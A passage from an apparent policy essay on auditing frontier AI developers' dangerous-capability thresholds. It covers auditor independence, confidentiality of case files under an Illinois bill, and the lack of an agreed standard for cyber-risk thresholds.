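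A regulator could remove most of this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, so it could collect audit fees the same way. A cheaper option is to have a second auditor regrade a small part of the sample. If the first auditor agreed with the rejection of 20 leads and the second thinks eight of them should have counted, the regulator has a good reason to look more closely.

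### Confidential files

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of their case files confidential, even from an auditor. Illinois lets them require auditors to work on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect the data but could prevent an auditor from repeating the harm calculation.

The auditor could instead regrade the cases and run the calculation on the developer's computers, then leave with only the totals, the kappa and the list of assumptions that reverse the result. These don't normally identify victims. Others would still find it hard to check the auditor's work, so the developer should keep the exact sample and the new grades for a later auditor. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, even state officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report, though the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

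### No agreed standard for a correct threshold

A harder problem is that nobody has agreed on what a correct threshold is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include several leading developers, finds some consensus on the dangers. Most companies' cyber thresholds concern either substantial help for people with little expertise or attacks a model can carry out alone. But companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or how much evidence it takes to show that a model has crossed a threshold. The consensus is also not very stable. The report, published 13 February, lists a cyber category for Anthropic, which dropped it from its policy later that month.

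An auditor can check much of the calibration without deciding where the threshold belongs. Two auditors with different views on acceptable risk should agree on whether the developer left out cases, whether its arithmetic is right and whether a small change in the prior reverses the answer. They could also test the threshold's wording by asking several people to apply it to the same cases. Meta's first cyber threshold, for example, refers to a corporate network with all its software updates installed and multi-factor login. Reviewers can check those two conditions much more easily than whether a target was "reasonably hardened".

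This kind of audit could still approve a dangerous threshold that a company had documented well. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for every company, with a shared test and a fixed computing budget. An auditor could then find that a company's own threshold was too high, even if the company had followed it perfectly. They acknowledge that no existing body can compel the necessary audits or penalise a company for missing a shared minimum. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.
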